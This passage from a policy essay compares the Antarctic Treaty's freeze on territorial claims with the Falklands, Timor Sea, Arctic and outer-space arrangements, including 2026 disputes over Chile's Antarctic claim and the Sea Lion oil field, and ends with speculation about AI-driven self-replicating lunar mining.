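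Governments do not have numbers like these and can badly misjudge even their rough sizes. In 1982 the Argentine junta expected Britain not to fight for the Falklands, so its estimate of p was much too high and its estimate of k much too low.

### The ambassador and the Chilean claim

On 6 October 2026 Brandon Judd, the US ambassador to Chile, answered a question about Antarctica at an online event of the Chilean Pacific Foundation. He said the subject was outside his jurisdiction but offered a legal opinion. Puranoticia's *Embajador de EE.UU. vuelve a generar controversia* quotes him as saying that under the treaty system no territory there belongs to any country, and therefore "there is no Antarctica that belongs to Chile". He added that Chile and Argentina claim some of the same land, and that the treaty system exists because of such disputes.

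By 9 October opposition lawmakers were demanding that Ambassador Judd leave the country, according to UA.News' *Chile’s opposition demands Ambassador Judd leave over Antarctica*. El Mostrador's *Ministro Alvarado sobre embajador Judd* (2026) reported on 13 October that fourteen deputies had asked the foreign minister to expel him. The Senate's leadership declared that Chile's sovereignty did not depend on recognition by any foreign nation. Judd had already annoyed many Chileans by suggesting they would have to work with Washington if they wanted help protecting their rights over the Strait of Magellan. The two governments were also in talks about tariffs and critical minerals.

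The United States may lawfully hold the position Judd stated, but the reason he gave for it is wrong. Limb (c) of Article IV lets the United States refuse to recognise Chile's claim, as it always has. But the treaty does not provide that no country owns territory in Antarctica, and limb (a) explicitly preserves Chile's claim. If Judd had said only that the United States recognises no claims there, he would have repeated a policy that the White House restated in May 2024, and would probably have caused much less fuss.

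Some Chilean replies also got the law wrong, in the other direction. In La Tercera's *Bancada PC e independientes exige salida de embajador Judd*, Communist and independent deputies correctly said that signing the treaty did not mean renouncing any claim. They then argued that no foreign ambassador may disregard Chile's rights in Antarctica, but limb (c) allows exactly that. The foreign minister, Francisco Pérez Mackenna, answered that Chile's sovereignty was perfectly defined and that treaties established it. That week the interior minister cited the 1881 and 1984 treaties with Argentina, but these deal with the far south of the Americas, and the 1984 treaty expressly leaves both countries' legal positions in Antarctica unchanged. No treaty confirms Chile's Antarctic claim, which rests on the 1940 decree and the history behind it.

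Chile almost certainly does not need to protest Judd's remark to protect its claim south of 60° South, because the remark cannot serve as a basis for denying that claim. El Mostrador's opinion article *Persona non grata* (2026) urged the government to expel the ambassador, arguing that in diplomacy words set precedents, and "silences too". This advice is sound in most territorial disputes, because a state that fails to protest can weaken its own case, and it still makes sense for the Strait of Magellan, which lies outside the treaty area. Chile's foreign ministry had no plans to send a protest note, according to La República's *Chile exige respeto a su soberanía tras dichos del embajador* (2026), and the interior minister dismissed the remarks as "media noise".

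The dispute did not breach the freeze. Neither country's legal position changed, and nobody proposed to alter the treaty. The dispute fit the ambiguity explanation quite closely, because an official had publicly contradicted what Chileans learn at school, and Chile's own government suffered most of the political damage.

### A Chinese station in the unclaimed sector

China plans to build its sixth Antarctic station at Cox Point in Marie Byrd Land, where the United States has perhaps its strongest basis for a territorial claim. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* reports that at the treaty parties' 2025 meeting in Milan, the environmental committee found China's draft study generally clear but asked how China would build and run the station and what other sites it had considered. The American delegation called the study inconsistent with those of other parties and wanted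 to see the work in person. Russia also plans to revive and build facilities in the area.

The treaty allows all of this, though none of it gives China title to territory, and the United States can only inspect. An American team visited the site of Qinling, China's fifth station, in 2020, while China was still building it, according to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*.

American worries are mostly about how the stations could be used. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a report that four of them can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Anna Wåhlin, a Swedish oceanographer who co-chairs the main international committee of Antarctic scientists, told AFP that China's polar research secretariat displays large maps of natural resources, oil and gold. Muntean reports that other analysts are less concerned, because communications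 from Antarctica are limited and China has installed the same or better equipment elsewhere.

Maps on a wall do not show that a government means to leave the treaty, but each new station slightly raises the chance that a breakout from the treaty would succeed. A station in Marie Byrd Land may raise it more than most, because the area has no claimant to object.

### American money, ships and papers

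During 2025 the United States seemed to be withdrawing from Antarctic affairs. The Trump administration asked Congress for $500 million for polar research and operations, well below recent budgets, and withdrew the last American research icebreaker from the Southern Ocean. The American delegation registered late for the treaty meeting in Milan and brought no papers. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, told Daily Maverick that the Americans had contributed more than a tenth of the 2024 meeting's roughly 249 papers. In Milan they doubted that setting another timetable for the annex on environmental liability was worth the meeting's time, and they opposed updating the manual on cleaning up old waste.

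Part of this has since been reversed. The inspection in the Larsemann Hills was the first American one since 2020, and Muntean notes that the $700 million from Congress was $20 million more than in 2024. American papers returned too. The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026), an Australian commentary, counts the working papers, the kind that propose a specific decision:

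| Country | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Australia | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Russia | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The commentary takes these figures as clear evidence that major powers are engaging less. By 2026 that was no longer true of the United States. The Russian and Chinese figures fall, but a drop from one paper to none could be chance. Paper counts also don't capture the main way China and Russia influence the meeting, which is by withholding consent.

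The research vessel has not come back. The Congressional Research Service points out that such a ship can also support inspections of other countries' stations. The right of inspection is less useful to a government that cannot easily reach a remote coast to check what is happening there.

### What Hiroshima could not decide

Besides the deadlocks over penguins, tourism and new voting members, the Hiroshima meeting of May 2026 had to deal with the war in Ukraine. According to The Strategist's article, the Ukrainian delegation demanded that Russia release a scientist who, it said, was being held on false charges, and Russia rejected the accusation. Russia argued that cooperation was a "binding legal duty" and that parties should report restrictions affecting operations in Antarctica, which the article describes as an attempt to expose double standards. Spain proposed a station run jointly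 by the parties. The chairman, Hideki Uyama, had said before the meeting that international divisions seemed to be carrying over into Antarctic affairs.

The commentary's conclusion that the core of the system is "rotten" goes too far, even on its own evidence. The same meeting created two specially protected areas, revised the management plans of thirteen others and reaffirmed peaceful use and scientific cooperation. Environmental protection and tourism matter a great deal, but the parties can fail to agree on both without affecting anyone's claim.

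A state would breach the freeze if, for example, it announced a new claim or ordered a foreign station out of a sector it claims. No state did either between 2024 and 2026, and Muntean, writing in 2025, knew of no country that wanted to change Article IV or abandon the meetings. The nearest thing to a breach remains Argentina's 2020 law on its continental shelf.

Deadlock cannot remove the freeze, but it can weaken it by making membership less valuable. If the meetings stop producing rules that a government wants, s falls. In the invented example where mining pays modestly, the claimant stays because 36 is less than 45. If years of failed meetings cut s from 15 to 5, the 45 drops to 35 and the claimant leaves, even though the oil is worth no more than before.

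## Other disputes that were set aside without being settled

Setting disputes aside may have worked in Antarctica for reasons specific to the continent. Governments have also put off disputes over the Falkland Islands, the seabed of the Timor Sea and parts of the Arctic, with mixed results. The Falklands are the most useful comparison because Britain and Argentina, whose Antarctic claims overlap, tried almost the same wording as the treaty in their dispute over the islands, a few hundred kilometres farther north.

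### The Falklands formula of 1989

Britain has governed the Falklands since 1833, and about 3,500 people live there. After the 1982 war, Britain and Argentina had no diplomatic relations, and neither could easily discuss trade or fishing without seeming to concede something about the islands. In October 1989 their delegations met in Madrid and dealt with sovereignty first.

Britain and Argentina set aside their dispute over the islands in the second paragraph of their *Joint Statement of 19 October 1989* (1989). Like the first paragraph of Article IV, its opening part bars anyone from interpreting the talks as a change in either side's position or as recognition of the other's. The rest, like Article IV's rule on conduct, provides that no act by Britain, Argentina or third parties "as a consequence and in implementation of" what the two governments agree can be a basis for affirming, supporting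 or denying either position.

That last phrase makes the formula much narrower than Article IV, under which no act in Antarctica can support or undermine a claim while the treaty is in force. The Falklands formula excludes only acts that carry out a joint agreement. If the two countries survey fish stocks together, neither can cite the survey as evidence, but if Britain licenses an oil company on its own, the licence is still an act of administration that may support its title. The formula also does not ban new or larger claims. On the day of the agreement, the British delegate, Sir Crispin Tickell, announced that Britain would widen the territorial sea around the islands from three to twelve nautical miles. Britain also kept its garrison and continued to exclude Argentine warships from a protection zone.

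The formula quickly got the two governments talking. They restored consular relations at once, lifted the remaining trade restrictions and dropped their claims for war damage. Full diplomatic relations followed in February 1990, according to the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee's *Seventh Report*. By then diplomats were calling the formula the "sovereignty umbrella", a term that appears in the introduction to the British and Argentine Governments' *Joint Statement of 15 February 1990* (1990).

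### Fish, oil and two readings of one map

The two sides dealt with fishing first. Squid migrate between Argentine waters and those around the islands, so overfishing in one area harms the fishery in the other. From 1990 a joint commission exchanged catch data and recommended conservation measures, while each side continued to license ships in the waters it controlled. The islands' government sold licences to foreign fleets and became far richer. Argentina stopped taking part in the commission in the mid-2000s.

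On 27 September 1995 Britain and Argentina signed a declaration on offshore oil that included its own version of the sovereignty formula. They promised to cooperate throughout the south-west Atlantic and set up a special area for joint work, straddling the line between Argentine waters and those around the islands. Britain took this to mean that the islands could license the rest of their waters alone, and the islands' government invited bids that October. Argentina took the cooperation to cover the whole disputed area.

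In March 2007, a few days before the 25th anniversary of its invasion of the Falklands, Argentina cancelled the declaration. It accused Britain of an "abusive interpretation" of the area and of holding a "unilateral" licensing round. MercoPress' *Argentina Repudiates Joint Declaration over Oil* (2007) disputes this account, noting that each government had attached a statement of its full claim to the agreement. The Foreign Office regretted the decision but conceded that there had been little joint activity for several years, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's decision “in no way helps” with its Falklands claims* (2007).

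A phrase with two readings had worked well in the 1980 convention on Antarctic fishing because an international commission sets the catch limits off the continent whichever reading is right. In the Falklands, the two readings differed on who could sell a drilling licence north of the islands. Britain controlled those waters, so its reading prevailed in practice, and Argentina gained nothing by staying in the agreement.

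Argentina left the 1989 formula in place, so the umbrella outlasted most of the cooperation under it.

### The Sea Lion oil field

Nobody had found oil worth producing when Argentina cancelled the declaration. In 2010 the British company Rockhopper Exploration found oil at Sea Lion, about 220 kilometres north of the islands, then spent years looking for partners and money. In December 2025 Rockhopper and Israel's Navitas Petroleum, which owns 65 per cent of the project, committed to developing the field at a cost of roughly $2.2 billion. They expect to start producing oil in early 2028. Reports of the field's size range from 310 million to 1.7 billion barrels.

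MercoPress' *Argentina warns it could 'fully exercise all actions' over Falklands oil drilling* (2026) reported that Argentina's foreign ministry called the plans "unlawful" in June 2026. On 3 September President Javier Milei said in a televised speech that Sea Lion was a "clear and present danger" to Argentina's claim, and promised sanctions against the companies. The same day Donald Trump suggested in an interview that he would not back Britain in a fight over the islands. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about the U.K.-controlled Falkland Islands*, there were growing signs that Washington was reviewing its position. For decades the United States had recognised that Britain administers the islands while taking no side on who owns them.

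Milei faces an election in October 2027, and American support for his claim would seriously damage US relations with Britain, so the review may come to nothing. It still shows a weakness of two-party formulas like the 1989 statement, which cannot stop an outside power from changing sides. Because no court can decide the dispute, a change of side by the United States would be one of the few events that could alter the balance between Britain and Argentina.

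On 21 September the British side extended the field's production licences by five years, according to Diario de Cuyo's *El Tribunal del Mar rechazó el pedido argentino*. A week later Argentina began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Milei also gave Britain two weeks to halt the project (Mishra, 2026, *Argentina warns UK of legal action over Sea Lion oil development*). When the deadline passed, Argentina asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg for an interim order to stop work until the arbitrators could hear the case. The filing, dated 13 October, opens ITLOS's *Case concerning hydrocarbon exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026).

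The tribunal refused Argentina's request by 18 votes to 3 on 28 November. A coastal state's rights over the seabed come from its ownership of the coast, so the judges could not decide whether Britain had infringed Argentina's rights without deciding who owns the islands. MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026) quotes their conclusion that deciding ownership would mean applying "not the Convention but other rules of international law". They did not consider whether drilling would do irreparable harm. A day earlier a federal court in Argentina had ordered the two companies to stop, according to Fakti.bg's *Argentina’s request to halt Sea Lion rejected*, but Argentina does not control the waters where they work.

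The tribunal did put three British assurances on record. Drilling will not begin before 21 March 2027, extraction will not begin before March 2028, and Britain will grant no new licences while its licensing regime is suspended. Blaha (2026), in *ITLOS says no on Sea Lion*, thinks that in practice this looks a lot like a pause on new activity. That seems generous, because the companies already had their licence extension and had scheduled drilling for March 2027 and production for 2028, so Britain promised little more than to keep to the existing timetable.

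As Eurasia Review's *The Sea Lion Order* argues, delay in such a dispute favours whoever is already in possession, since the wells may be pumping before the arbitrators consider the merits. The Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion* says Argentina could frame its case to avoid the question of who owns the Falkland Islands, much as the Philippines avoided questions of ownership when it won against China in 2016. Even if that succeeded, title to the islands would remain unsettled, as it has been since 1833.

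### The duty to make provisional arrangements

Argentina had also argued that Britain should not act alone in disputed waters. The 1982 law of the sea convention contains a duty of this sort, worded identically in Article 74(3) for exclusive economic zones and Article 83(3) for continental shelves. Until neighbours agree on a boundary, they must "make every effort to enter into provisional arrangements of a practical nature" and must not jeopardise or hamper the final agreement. These arrangements do not prejudice where the boundary is eventually drawn.

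The duty requires states only to try, so failing to reach an arrangement does not in itself breach it. In 2000 Suriname's navy ordered a drilling rig out of waters that Guyana also claimed. Arbitrators ruled in 2007 that one state may run seismic surveys alone in disputed waters, because they leave no lasting mark, but that exploratory drilling needs the consent of both. They found that both governments had breached the duty, partly by not trying hard enough to reach an arrangement. In 2015 a special chamber of the Hamburg tribunal ordered Ghana to start no new drilling in waters that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed, but let existing operations continue.

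Argentina could not use this precedent. Blaha, who had expected it to apply, reports that in paragraph 100 of the November order the judges limited the duty to pairs of states with undisputed coasts and overlapping maritime zones. Ownership of the Falklands coast is disputed. The same reasoning would exclude the coast of the Antarctic Peninsula.

Disputes over sea boundaries are also easier to suspend than disputes over land. Courts draw sea boundaries mainly from the shape of the coasts, and they ignore oil wells unless the wells show that the two states had tacitly agreed on a line. Drilling may win a state the oil but does almost nothing for its legal case, so states don't race to create evidence as they did when they built huts on Deception Island. The parties mainly have to agree on how to divide the money.

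### Sharing the Timor Sea

Australia and Indonesia fixed most of their seabed boundary in 1972. Portugal, which then governed East Timor, refused to take part, leaving a gap. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and then negotiated with Australia to close the gap. Indonesia wanted a boundary halfway between the coasts, while Australia wanted one much nearer to Timor, along a deep trench.

In December 1989, the foreign ministers of Australia and Indonesia signed the Timor Gap Treaty in an aircraft over the Timor Sea. It divided the gap into three zones. In the largest, a joint authority issued contracts to oil companies and the governments split the revenue equally. Each government ran one of the outer zones and paid the other a small share of the tax it collected there. Under the treaty, no act or activity while it was in force would prejudice either state's position on a permanent boundary.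 This clause is broader than the formula Britain and Argentina had agreed on the Falklands in Madrid two months earlier, and close to Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty.

The East Timorese had no say and received no share of their own. Very few governments accepted Indonesia's annexation, and the United Nations still regarded Portugal as the lawful administrator. Portugal took Australia to the International Court of Justice, but in 1995 the Court declined to rule because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to the case.

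In 1999 the East Timorese voted for independence, and Australia's treaty with Indonesia lapsed. Australia then had to negotiate with a new state that urgently needed income. On 20 May 2002, the day Timor-Leste became independent, the two governments signed a replacement that gave Timor-Leste 90 per cent of the revenue from the joint area. Two months earlier Australia had withdrawn disputes over its maritime boundaries from the compulsory jurisdiction of international courts, so Timor-Leste could not ask them to rule on whether it was entitled to more.

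The largest undeveloped gas field, Greater Sunrise, lies mostly outside the joint area. The governments agreed to treat 20.1 per cent of it as inside and the rest as Australian. Timor-Leste's share of the field's revenue was therefore 90 per cent of 20.1 per cent, or about 18 per cent. Later agreements raised that share.

| Agreement | Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise revenue | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
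| Treaty of 2002 and field agreement of 2003 | About 18% | Undecided |
| Treaty of 2006 | 50% | Undecided, with claims suspended for up to 50 years |
| Treaty of 2018 | 70% with a pipeline to Timor-Leste, 80% with one to Australia | Settled |

The 2006 treaty looks most like a freeze of claims. Australia and Timor-Leste promised that for 50 years they would not press their boundary claims or take them to any court. The freeze lasted about ten years. A former Australian intelligence officer alleged that Australia had bugged the Timorese cabinet's offices during the negotiations, and in 2013 Timor-Leste began arbitration to have the treaty declared invalid. In 2016 it turned to conciliation, in which a neutral commission helps the parties reach agreement but cannot impose one. A state can be required to take part in conciliation even if it keeps its boundaries away from the courts. Australia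 objected, lost, and then negotiated seriously. Timor-Leste ended the 2006 treaty with Australia's acceptance in 2017, and in March 2018 the two governments signed a boundary treaty, which took effect the next year. In the central part of the sea, the boundary runs roughly halfway between the two coasts.

Under the new boundary, the former joint area belongs to Timor-Leste, but by then companies had extracted most of the oil and gas from its main field. The treaty also ruled out compensation for past extraction, so the temporary split had already determined who received most of the area's revenue. Timor-Leste's 90 per cent share was close to what it would have received as owner, so the delay cost it little on that field. But Australia had collected all the tax from two other fields just west of the joint area.

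### Why the Arctic has no such treaty

People have proposed copying the Antarctic Treaty in the Arctic for more than half a century, but the Arctic's military importance was an obstacle even before the treaty existed. On 2 May 1958, the day the United States sent out invitations to negotiate the Antarctic Treaty, the Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal at the UN Security Council for international inspection of the Arctic to guard against surprise attack. The Soviet Union later accepted inspection at any time in Antarctica. But the Arctic Ocean was the shortest route for bombers and missiles between the two countries, and the Soviet navy's main submarine bases were on its shore.

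As relations improved, Mikhail Gorbachev revived the idea in a 1987 speech at Murmansk, calling for the Arctic to become a zone of peace, with limits on naval activity and cooperation in science and environmental protection. The eight Arctic states took up the proposals for cooperation but not the limits on naval activity. When they founded the Arctic Council in 1996, they specified that it should not deal with military security.

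Interest in an Arctic treaty revived after a Russian expedition planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole in 2007 and the summer sea ice shrank to a record low. In May 2008 the five states on the Arctic Ocean's coast, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States, declared in Ilulissat, Greenland, that the law of the sea gave them what they needed and that they saw no need for a new comprehensive regime. That October the European Parliament nonetheless called for an Arctic treaty inspired by the Antarctic one, while acknowledging that people live in the north. The European Commission did not pursue the idea.

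The coastal states had an interest in that answer, since a new treaty would have given outsiders a say. But the difference is real, because about four million people live in the Arctic, many of them Indigenous, and its land has recognised owners. The only disputed land was Hans Island, a barren rock between Canada and Greenland, which Canada and Denmark divided in 2022. A freeze would therefore have had almost no land claims to suspend. Russia, Denmark and Canada have filed overlapping claims to the seabed around the North Pole, but each expects to keep a large area under the existing rules.

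Smaller Arctic agreements have used parts of the Antarctic method. Canada regards the Northwest Passage as its internal waters, while the United States regards it as an international strait. In 1985 the American icebreaker *Polar Sea* sailed through it without asking Canada's permission. Three years later the United States promised that its icebreakers would seek Canada's consent, and both countries agreed that neither the agreement nor any practice under it affected their legal positions. Canada thus controls visits by American icebreakers but cannot cite that control as evidence against the United States.

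Norway and the Soviet Union disputed about 175,000 square kilometres of the Barents Sea. From 1978 they allowed fishing in an area covering much of it, and each policed its own ships and any others it had licensed. They renewed this arrangement every year, and it did not affect either country's position on the boundary. By the mid-1980s they had also stopped looking for oil in the disputed waters. In 2010 Norway and Russia agreed on a boundary that divided the area into two nearly equal parts, and agreed to exploit jointly any oil field that crosses it.

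Nine states and the European Union have banned commercial fishing in the high seas around the North Pole from 2021 until at least 2037. This agreement is a standstill, and it was easy to sign because no one was fishing there yet, so no one had a catch to give up.

### What separates the cases

| Arrangement | What the parties set aside | Who could act meanwhile | Who was paid | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
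| Antarctica, since 1961 | The strength of all claims to land | Any party, for peaceful purposes, but not mining | Nobody from minerals | Still in force |
| Falklands, from 1989 | The legal effect of joint acts | Each side in the waters it controlled | Mainly the islands' government, from fishing licences | Argentina left the oil agreement, but the formula remains |
| Timor Sea, 1989–2019 | The seabed boundary | Companies under joint contracts | Both governments, in changing shares | Final settlement |
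| Barents Sea, 1978–2011 | The sea boundary | Both fishing fleets, but no oil companies | Each side from its own catch | Final settlement |
| Central Arctic Ocean, since 2021 | Commercial fishing | Scientists | Nobody | Still in force |

Who earned money during the suspension seems to explain these cases better than the value of the resource does. The Timor Sea produced billions of dollars while its boundary was undecided, and Argentina left the Falklands oil agreement before anybody had found oil worth producing. In Antarctica and the central Arctic no one could exploit the resource, and in the Timor and Barents seas both sides received something. Around the Falklands, Britain held the waters and sold the licences, so it lost nothing by waiting. Argentina got almost nothing from the oil agreement, so under the stay-or-leave condition it had little reason to stay.

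Agreements between governments can also fail when they disregard the people affected. The 1989 Timor treaty suited both signatories, but it ended once the East Timorese, who had no part in it, gained a state. In the Falklands, all but three of the islanders who voted in 2013 chose to remain British, and a British government is unlikely to share control of their waters against their wishes. Argentina denies that the islanders have a right to decide the matter. This problem did not arise in Antarctica, which has no permanent residents who could reject what the governments arranged.

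A way to reopen the bargain probably helps too. Timor-Leste improved its share three times without a breakout, partly because conciliation gave it, as the weaker state, some leverage. Argentina has sought similar leverage in Hamburg but has not yet found it.

Five arrangements are too few to establish a rule. There are nearly as many plausible conditions as cases, and the conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can tell which ones matter. The cases are also not independent, since the drafters of the 1989 arrangement could copy Article IV. Choosing other cases would also have given a bleaker picture. In 2002 China and the states of South-East Asia promised restraint in the South China Sea without prejudice to their claims, but about a decade later China began building artificial islands there.

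A single case can still disprove a general rule. The Timor Sea shows that governments can exploit a valuable resource before settling who owns it, and the Falklands show that wording like Article IV's is not enough by itself to set a dispute aside. Britain and Argentina come closest to a controlled experiment, because the governments are the same on both sides of 60° South. But north of that line there are inhabitants, a British garrison, a commercial oil field and no superpower with a vote, and any of these could explain the difference in outcome.

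## Suspending claims to space and other unowned resources

The Moon and the asteroids have no inhabitants to consult, garrisons or owners, so a freeze on claims there would avoid much of what went wrong around the Falklands. Nobody earns money from mining them yet. But the Antarctic freeze may have depended on the continent being worth little, and some researchers argue that advanced AI could make the solar system's resources worth far more than anything on Earth.

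### How a short lead could become a permanent one

The argument comes mainly from Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) begins with a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does a job that pays $50,000 a year. Because the robot can work almost around the clock, its labour is worth about $250,000 a year, against running costs of perhaps $25,000. It pays for itself in under six months, and its owner can spend the income on more robots. In another toy calculation, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think peak growth could be much faster, but they do not claim to know how fast.

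Earth has room for a good deal of this growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and capturing the light that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans would multiply the energy supply by a hundred. Most of the room for further growth is in space, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Forethought usually rounds the potential gain to a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

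Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that a country that seized most of these resources could dominate the others economically without attacking anyone. The size of its advantage would depend on whether the contest is winner-takes-all. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, a modest lead would become an overwhelming one. If it could take only its proportionate share, it could make an existing lead permanent but not gain one that way. One reason to expect the first outcome, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, is that latecomers would have to climb out of Earth's gravity, while an established industry in space would not.

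All of this is conjecture. The Forethought post describes itself as "speculative and tentative" and acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth much. A report from RAND, the American research institute, describes a competing view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead wears away, as has happened with earlier technologies. The disagreement matters for a freeze because waiting helps countries that are behind only if they can catch up in the meantime.

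### Delay, triggers and expiry dates

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues for delaying large-scale extraction of space resources so that the decision about who gets them stays open. Among the options he lists, states could ban the ownership or use of certain types or quantities of resources, require multilateral approval before anyone takes them, or settle for non-binding agreements and norms. One sample rule would stop any single country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output this century.

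The restrictions could also be conditional. MacAskill suggests that they might take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. He thinks governments ignore the subject because they regard very rapid expansion into space as extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. That should make a conditional promise easy to accept, since a government would give up nothing it expects to have. The ban on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean was easy to sign for much the same reason.

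The trigger would need careful drafting, however, because satellite broadband could set off a rule meant for asteroid mines. *Star Wars* (2025), a paper from the British left-wing think tank Common Wealth, cites a Bank of America estimate that the space industry could be worth $1.4 trillion by 2030. That would be close to 1 per cent of world output, and nearly all of it would come from satellites and launches. It would be better to count only material and energy taken from beyond Earth's orbit.

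States would also have to agree in advance on the rules that the trigger would bring into force, because negotiating them afterwards could take too long. An off-world industry that started at 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy and doubled every year would overtake it in seven years if Earth's economy stood still. The Antarctic minerals convention took six years to negotiate and never entered into force.

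MacAskill's other main suggestion is that new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. They could expire after 20 years, or after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation, since an intelligence explosion might pack decades of change into one year. His precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He warns that everyone might spend heavily on gaining influence just before each renewal.

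He says the ideas on the list "aren't deeply vetted" and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful. None of them would freeze claims as the Antarctic Treaty does, because they limit what states may do, whereas Article IV prevents what states do from counting for or against a claim.

### No one may own the Moon, but perhaps its ore

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has 118 parties (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*). Article II of the treaty bans any national appropriation of the Moon or other celestial bodies, including "by means of use or occupation". One of its models was the Antarctic Treaty, which a United Nations legal subcommittee called an "excellent precedent" in 1962 (quoted in Padden). But the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty had no earlier claims to preserve, so they could forbid territorial claims outright.

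The ban on owning territory has held. The United States stressed that its astronauts' flag did not make the Moon American. When Gregory Nemitz, an American who claimed to own the asteroid Eros, sued his government because a NASA probe had landed there, the courts rejected the case.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers material that somebody digs up. Some say it does, because property rights depend on a state, and a state that cannot own the ground cannot give a company title to what is in it. Others compare ore to fish from the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them even though nobody owns the water. Practice gives the second view some support. Nobody disputes that the United States owns the 382 kilograms of rock its astronauts brought back from the Moon, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned a few grains of Soviet moon dust. But ownership of small samples is a weak precedent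 for commercial mining.

Under the Moon Agreement of 1979, resources still in the ground cannot become anyone's property, and placing equipment on the surface creates no right of ownership. The parties also promised to set up an international regime for exploitation once exploitation was about to become feasible. This postponed a final settlement, and lawyers argued over whether mining was allowed in the meantime. According to Common Wealth, the L5 Society, a group of American space enthusiasts, campaigned successfully against ratification in the United States. Other space powers also stayed out, and none of the agreement's 17 parties can launch people into space.

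In 2015 the United States passed an act that gives its citizens the right to own, transport, use and sell resources they extract in space, while disclaiming any American sovereignty there. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have since passed similar laws. In April 2020 President Trump issued an order stating that the United States does not regard outer space as a global commons. That October, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles which hold that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Dozens more states have signed since.

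| | Antarctica | The Moon and other celestial bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | Seven claims, neither accepted nor given up | No state may claim any |
| Minerals | Banned, except for research | Disputed, but some national laws allow ownership after extraction |
| Access to others' stations | At any time | With advance notice, on a reciprocal basis |
| Effect of a long presence | No title | No title, but perhaps control of a good site |

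The Antarctic parties froze territorial claims and later banned mining in the Madrid Protocol, whereas space law bans territorial claims but leaves mining open. A rule that a base on the Moon cannot support a territorial claim would add nothing, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty already bans such claims. States would compete for ore and the best mining sites, and they don't need to claim territory for either.

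Good sites on the Moon are scarce. At the south pole, ridges with long periods of sunlight stand next to dark craters that probably hold ice, which a base could turn into drinking water or rocket fuel. The Artemis Accords provide for "safety zones" around operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. New Space Economy, a trade website that compares the Moon with Antarctica in detail, warns that these zones could become a way to control places before any shared institution exists to restrain them. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan likewise expect the first arrivals to take the best sites and later ones to work around them.

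### A draft clause

The following draft is an original illustration, not a published proposal. It carries Article IV over to resources as closely as possible.

1. Nothing in this agreement is a renunciation of any right to take, own or use space resources that a party or its nationals may have, or a recognition of any such right.
2. No act or activity that takes place while this agreement is in force can support or weaken a right to space resources, or give anyone priority at any site.
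3. While this agreement is in force, no party may assert or grant new rights over resources that nobody has yet extracted.

Under paragraph 1, the United States could keep its 2015 act and its reading of the Outer Space Treaty, and a party to the Moon Agreement could still maintain that the ore is the common heritage of mankind. Under paragraph 2, a safety zone would not count as evidence of a right to the ice beneath it, though other missions would still have to respect it for safety. Paragraph 3, the equivalent of the Antarctic ban on new claims, would stop governments from selling exclusive licences to particular craters under their existing laws.

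Both camps could probably sign this, since each would give up very little.

### A plant that copies itself

Suppose the agreement runs from 2030 to 2050, and in 2035 an American company lands an automated plant on a sunlit ridge near the lunar south pole. The plant digs up soil, extracts metals and builds copies of itself. Nobody has made such a machine, but a NASA study in 1980 sketched one that would weigh about 100 tonnes and reproduce itself in a year. The draft clause does not forbid the plant, just as Article IV does not forbid new stations.

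In 2050 the agreement ends and a Chinese company lands its first plant. How far behind the company is depends on how fast the American plants have multiplied.

| Time for the American plants to double | American plants in 2050 | Chinese plants in 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They cannot copy themselves | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 8 | 1 |
| 2.5 years | 64 | 1 |
| 1 year | 32,768 | 1 |

The two companies are legally equal, because the American one cannot rely on anything it did during those fifteen years. But if the number of American plants doubled every two and a half years, the company now has 64 of them on the best ridges, and the Chinese company must take what is left. If both fleets then grow at the same rate, the American company keeps its 64-to-1 lead until one of them runs out of room. A state that has run an Antarctic station for forty years has no comparable advantage, because the station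 does not build more stations.

It would also be unclear who owned the 63 copies. Under the Outer Space Treaty, landing or building an object on a celestial body does not change who owns it. But the company made the copies from lunar metal, and the agreement deliberately left open whether the company could own that metal. A tribunal might one day award the metal to somebody else, but nobody is likely to dismantle 63 working plants to comply. Any ice the company had turned into rocket fuel would be gone. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Timor-Leste won its maritime boundary after companies had extracted most of the oil and gas from the main field.

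The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on claims would therefore fail here on its own. It removes the legal reward for arriving first, which was most of the reward for building a hut on Deception Island, but the reward for landing the plant is almost entirely physical.

### A limit on extraction

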